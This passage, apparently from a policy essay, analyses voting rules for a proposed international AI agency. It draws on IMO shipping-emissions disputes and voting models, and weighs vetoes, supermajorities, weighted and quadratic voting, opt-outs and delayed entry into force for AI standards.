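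Mandates should have no expiry date. The mandate of the Security Council's panel on Iran ran out in September 2026 because Russia and China vetoed its extension. If an AI agency's inspectors stayed in place until eight members voted to dismiss them, opponents would have to build a majority. Useless bodies would survive longer under this rule, so the council should have to vote on each body every five years. A body would stay in place if the vote to dismiss it tied or fell short.

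Consensus is the hardest to guard against, because members may come to treat it as the real rule. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in deciding by consensus. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all such organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide by consensus. The OPCW's Council, for example, has generally followed consensus in practice, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

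An AI treaty could let any member demand a vote, require the chair to hold it within 24 hours, and state that no practice of consensus removes this right. But members may not want to use the right. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was due to adopt a fuel standard and a price on ships' emissions. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* records that 57 states voted to postpone the decision for a year and 49 to proceed, while 29 abstained or were absent. If postponement had needed a majority of all 135, the motion would have fallen eleven votes short. Under the model clause, a motion to postpone does need a majority of all members, eight of the fifteen, however many vote. Such a rule would have forced a decision on the shipping standard, though members might have rejected it.

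The IMO did not vote in December 2026 either. Its Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because outvoted governments would have to carry out much of that work. But the delay favoured the minority. Most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, backed the original framework, yet members agreed to negotiate from a weaker text (Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026)).

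### Would a leading AI power join?

The most serious objection to the clause is that it allows no veto over standards, which threaten the leading AI powers more than sanctions do. Sanctions against the United States or China would be hard to enforce, so a veto over them protects those states from a fairly remote danger. But a majority can end a country's lead in AI by adopting a standard that limits the size of training runs. The government with the most advanced companies has the most to lose from such a standard, and it may refuse to join.

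Economic theory supports part of this objection. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, modelled an organisation that cannot compel its members to obey. A common action benefits each member by an amount *B*, but only if all of them take part. Some members face a low cost, *L*, which is less than *B*, and others a high cost, *H*, which is more. If members could be held to the result, the best rule would be to act whenever the number in favour is at least

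*N* × (*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*),

rounded up, where *N* is the number of members. With fifteen members, a benefit of 1 and costs of 0.4 and 1.8, the formula gives nine. Nine supporters gain 0.6 each and six opponents lose 0.8 each, for a total gain of 0.6. With eight supporters the total would be a loss.

In the model, though, an outvoted member obeys only if it values future cooperation more than what it would gain by defecting now. Majority voting is best when governments care enough about the future, but unanimity is the only workable rule when they care too little. Between these cases, if issues differ in importance, Maggi and Morelli found that it is best to require unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for low-stakes ones.

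That result supports dividing decisions into two groups by how much they matter, not by whether they are called sanctions or standards. A cap on training matters far more, at least to Washington and Beijing, than a common format for incident reports. The model also assumes that members choose the voting rule before they know which side they will take in future disputes. The United States and China can already guess that limits on advanced AI will bind them first, so they would probably demand more protection than the model suggests.

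The shipping dispute shows that a power without a veto can still resist a majority. In August 2025 four American cabinet members, including Rubio and Lutnick, declared in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the United States would not accept any environmental agreement that unduly burdened it. In October the State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for the framework, and the IMO then postponed the vote, according to the Sabin Center's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. The United States therefore risks less by joining a majority-rule body than the objection implies, but such a body may also fail to bind it.

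Defenders of the clause can reply that great powers sometimes retreat from their first demands. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) recounts the extensive debate over the veto's existence and scope, and argues that the outcome in 1945 was not inevitable. Moscow did drop its demand for a veto on discussion, but under pressure from the other great powers, whereas today the United States is the most reluctant great power. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

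In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump repeated the American opposition to global regulation of AI, while President Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, which describes no specific safety mechanism, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A dialogue needs no voting rule, and none of this suggests that Washington would soon accept a binding majority vote.

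### Substitutes for a veto over standards

Negotiators could offer a leading power something less than a veto. An opt-out is the easiest to accept. In the threshold example, the United States would keep its old reporting rule, and the agency would learn of only ten of the fifty additional runs. Opt-outs suit reporting formats and test methods, because the other members can still use the standard among themselves. They work poorly for limits on dangerous training because, as in Maggi and Morelli's model, some common actions work only if everybody takes part.

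A higher majority keeps the standard universal but makes it harder to pass. If standards needed twelve of the fifteen votes, the proposal with eleven would fail by one. Any four members could block a standard, whether they were the United States and three others or four small states. This would give some protection to a state that fears being singled out, but it would also give leverage to any group that wants something in return for its votes.

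Weighted votes would reflect power more directly. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, revived a method from a seventeenth-century Jewish community in Moravia in which a proposal must win two counts, one with equal votes and one with weighted votes. Suppose the weights followed computing capacity, with half for the United States, a fifth for China and the rest spread evenly among the other members. The eleven supporters would win the first count but hold only about 43 per cent of the second, so the United States would in effect have a veto. If the treaty capped each member's weight at 30 per cent and shared the excess among the others in proportion to their weights, the same eleven would hold about 60 per cent and win.

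Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, suggested quadratic voting as a way to measure how strongly a state objects. Members pay for votes, and the total price rises with the square of the number bought. If the eleven supporters and the American ally each bought one vote, the United States would need eleven to defeat the threshold, at 121 times the price of one. It could afford that on a few vital questions but not on every standard. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon. Rich states would also have an advantage unless each state received a fixed budget of votes.

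Delay gives an outvoted state time to adapt or to persuade others to reconsider. The IMO uses tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect after a set period unless enough states object, and BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, expected the emissions rules to enter into force that way. After the postponement, King & Spalding estimated that a framework adopted in October 2026 would take effect on 1 March 2028 at the earliest, more than sixteen months later. AI standards would become outdated in that time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁵ operations would by then achieve what had taken more than 4 × 10²⁵ when the council voted. That would offset much of the tenfold cut before it took effect. After a delay of 90 days, the same run would achieve what had taken about 30 per cent more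 computation at the time of the vote.

These substitutes work best in combination, with stricter voting rules for standards that could burden a state more. Reporting rules could pass with eight votes and take effect after 90 days, with opt-outs only for matters of format. Limits that stop a training run could need twelve votes, including more than half of the weighted vote, with each state's weight capped. If the United States or China still refused, the treaty could add a veto over those limits for its first five years. That veto should lapse automatically, because its holders would be unlikely to vote to end it.
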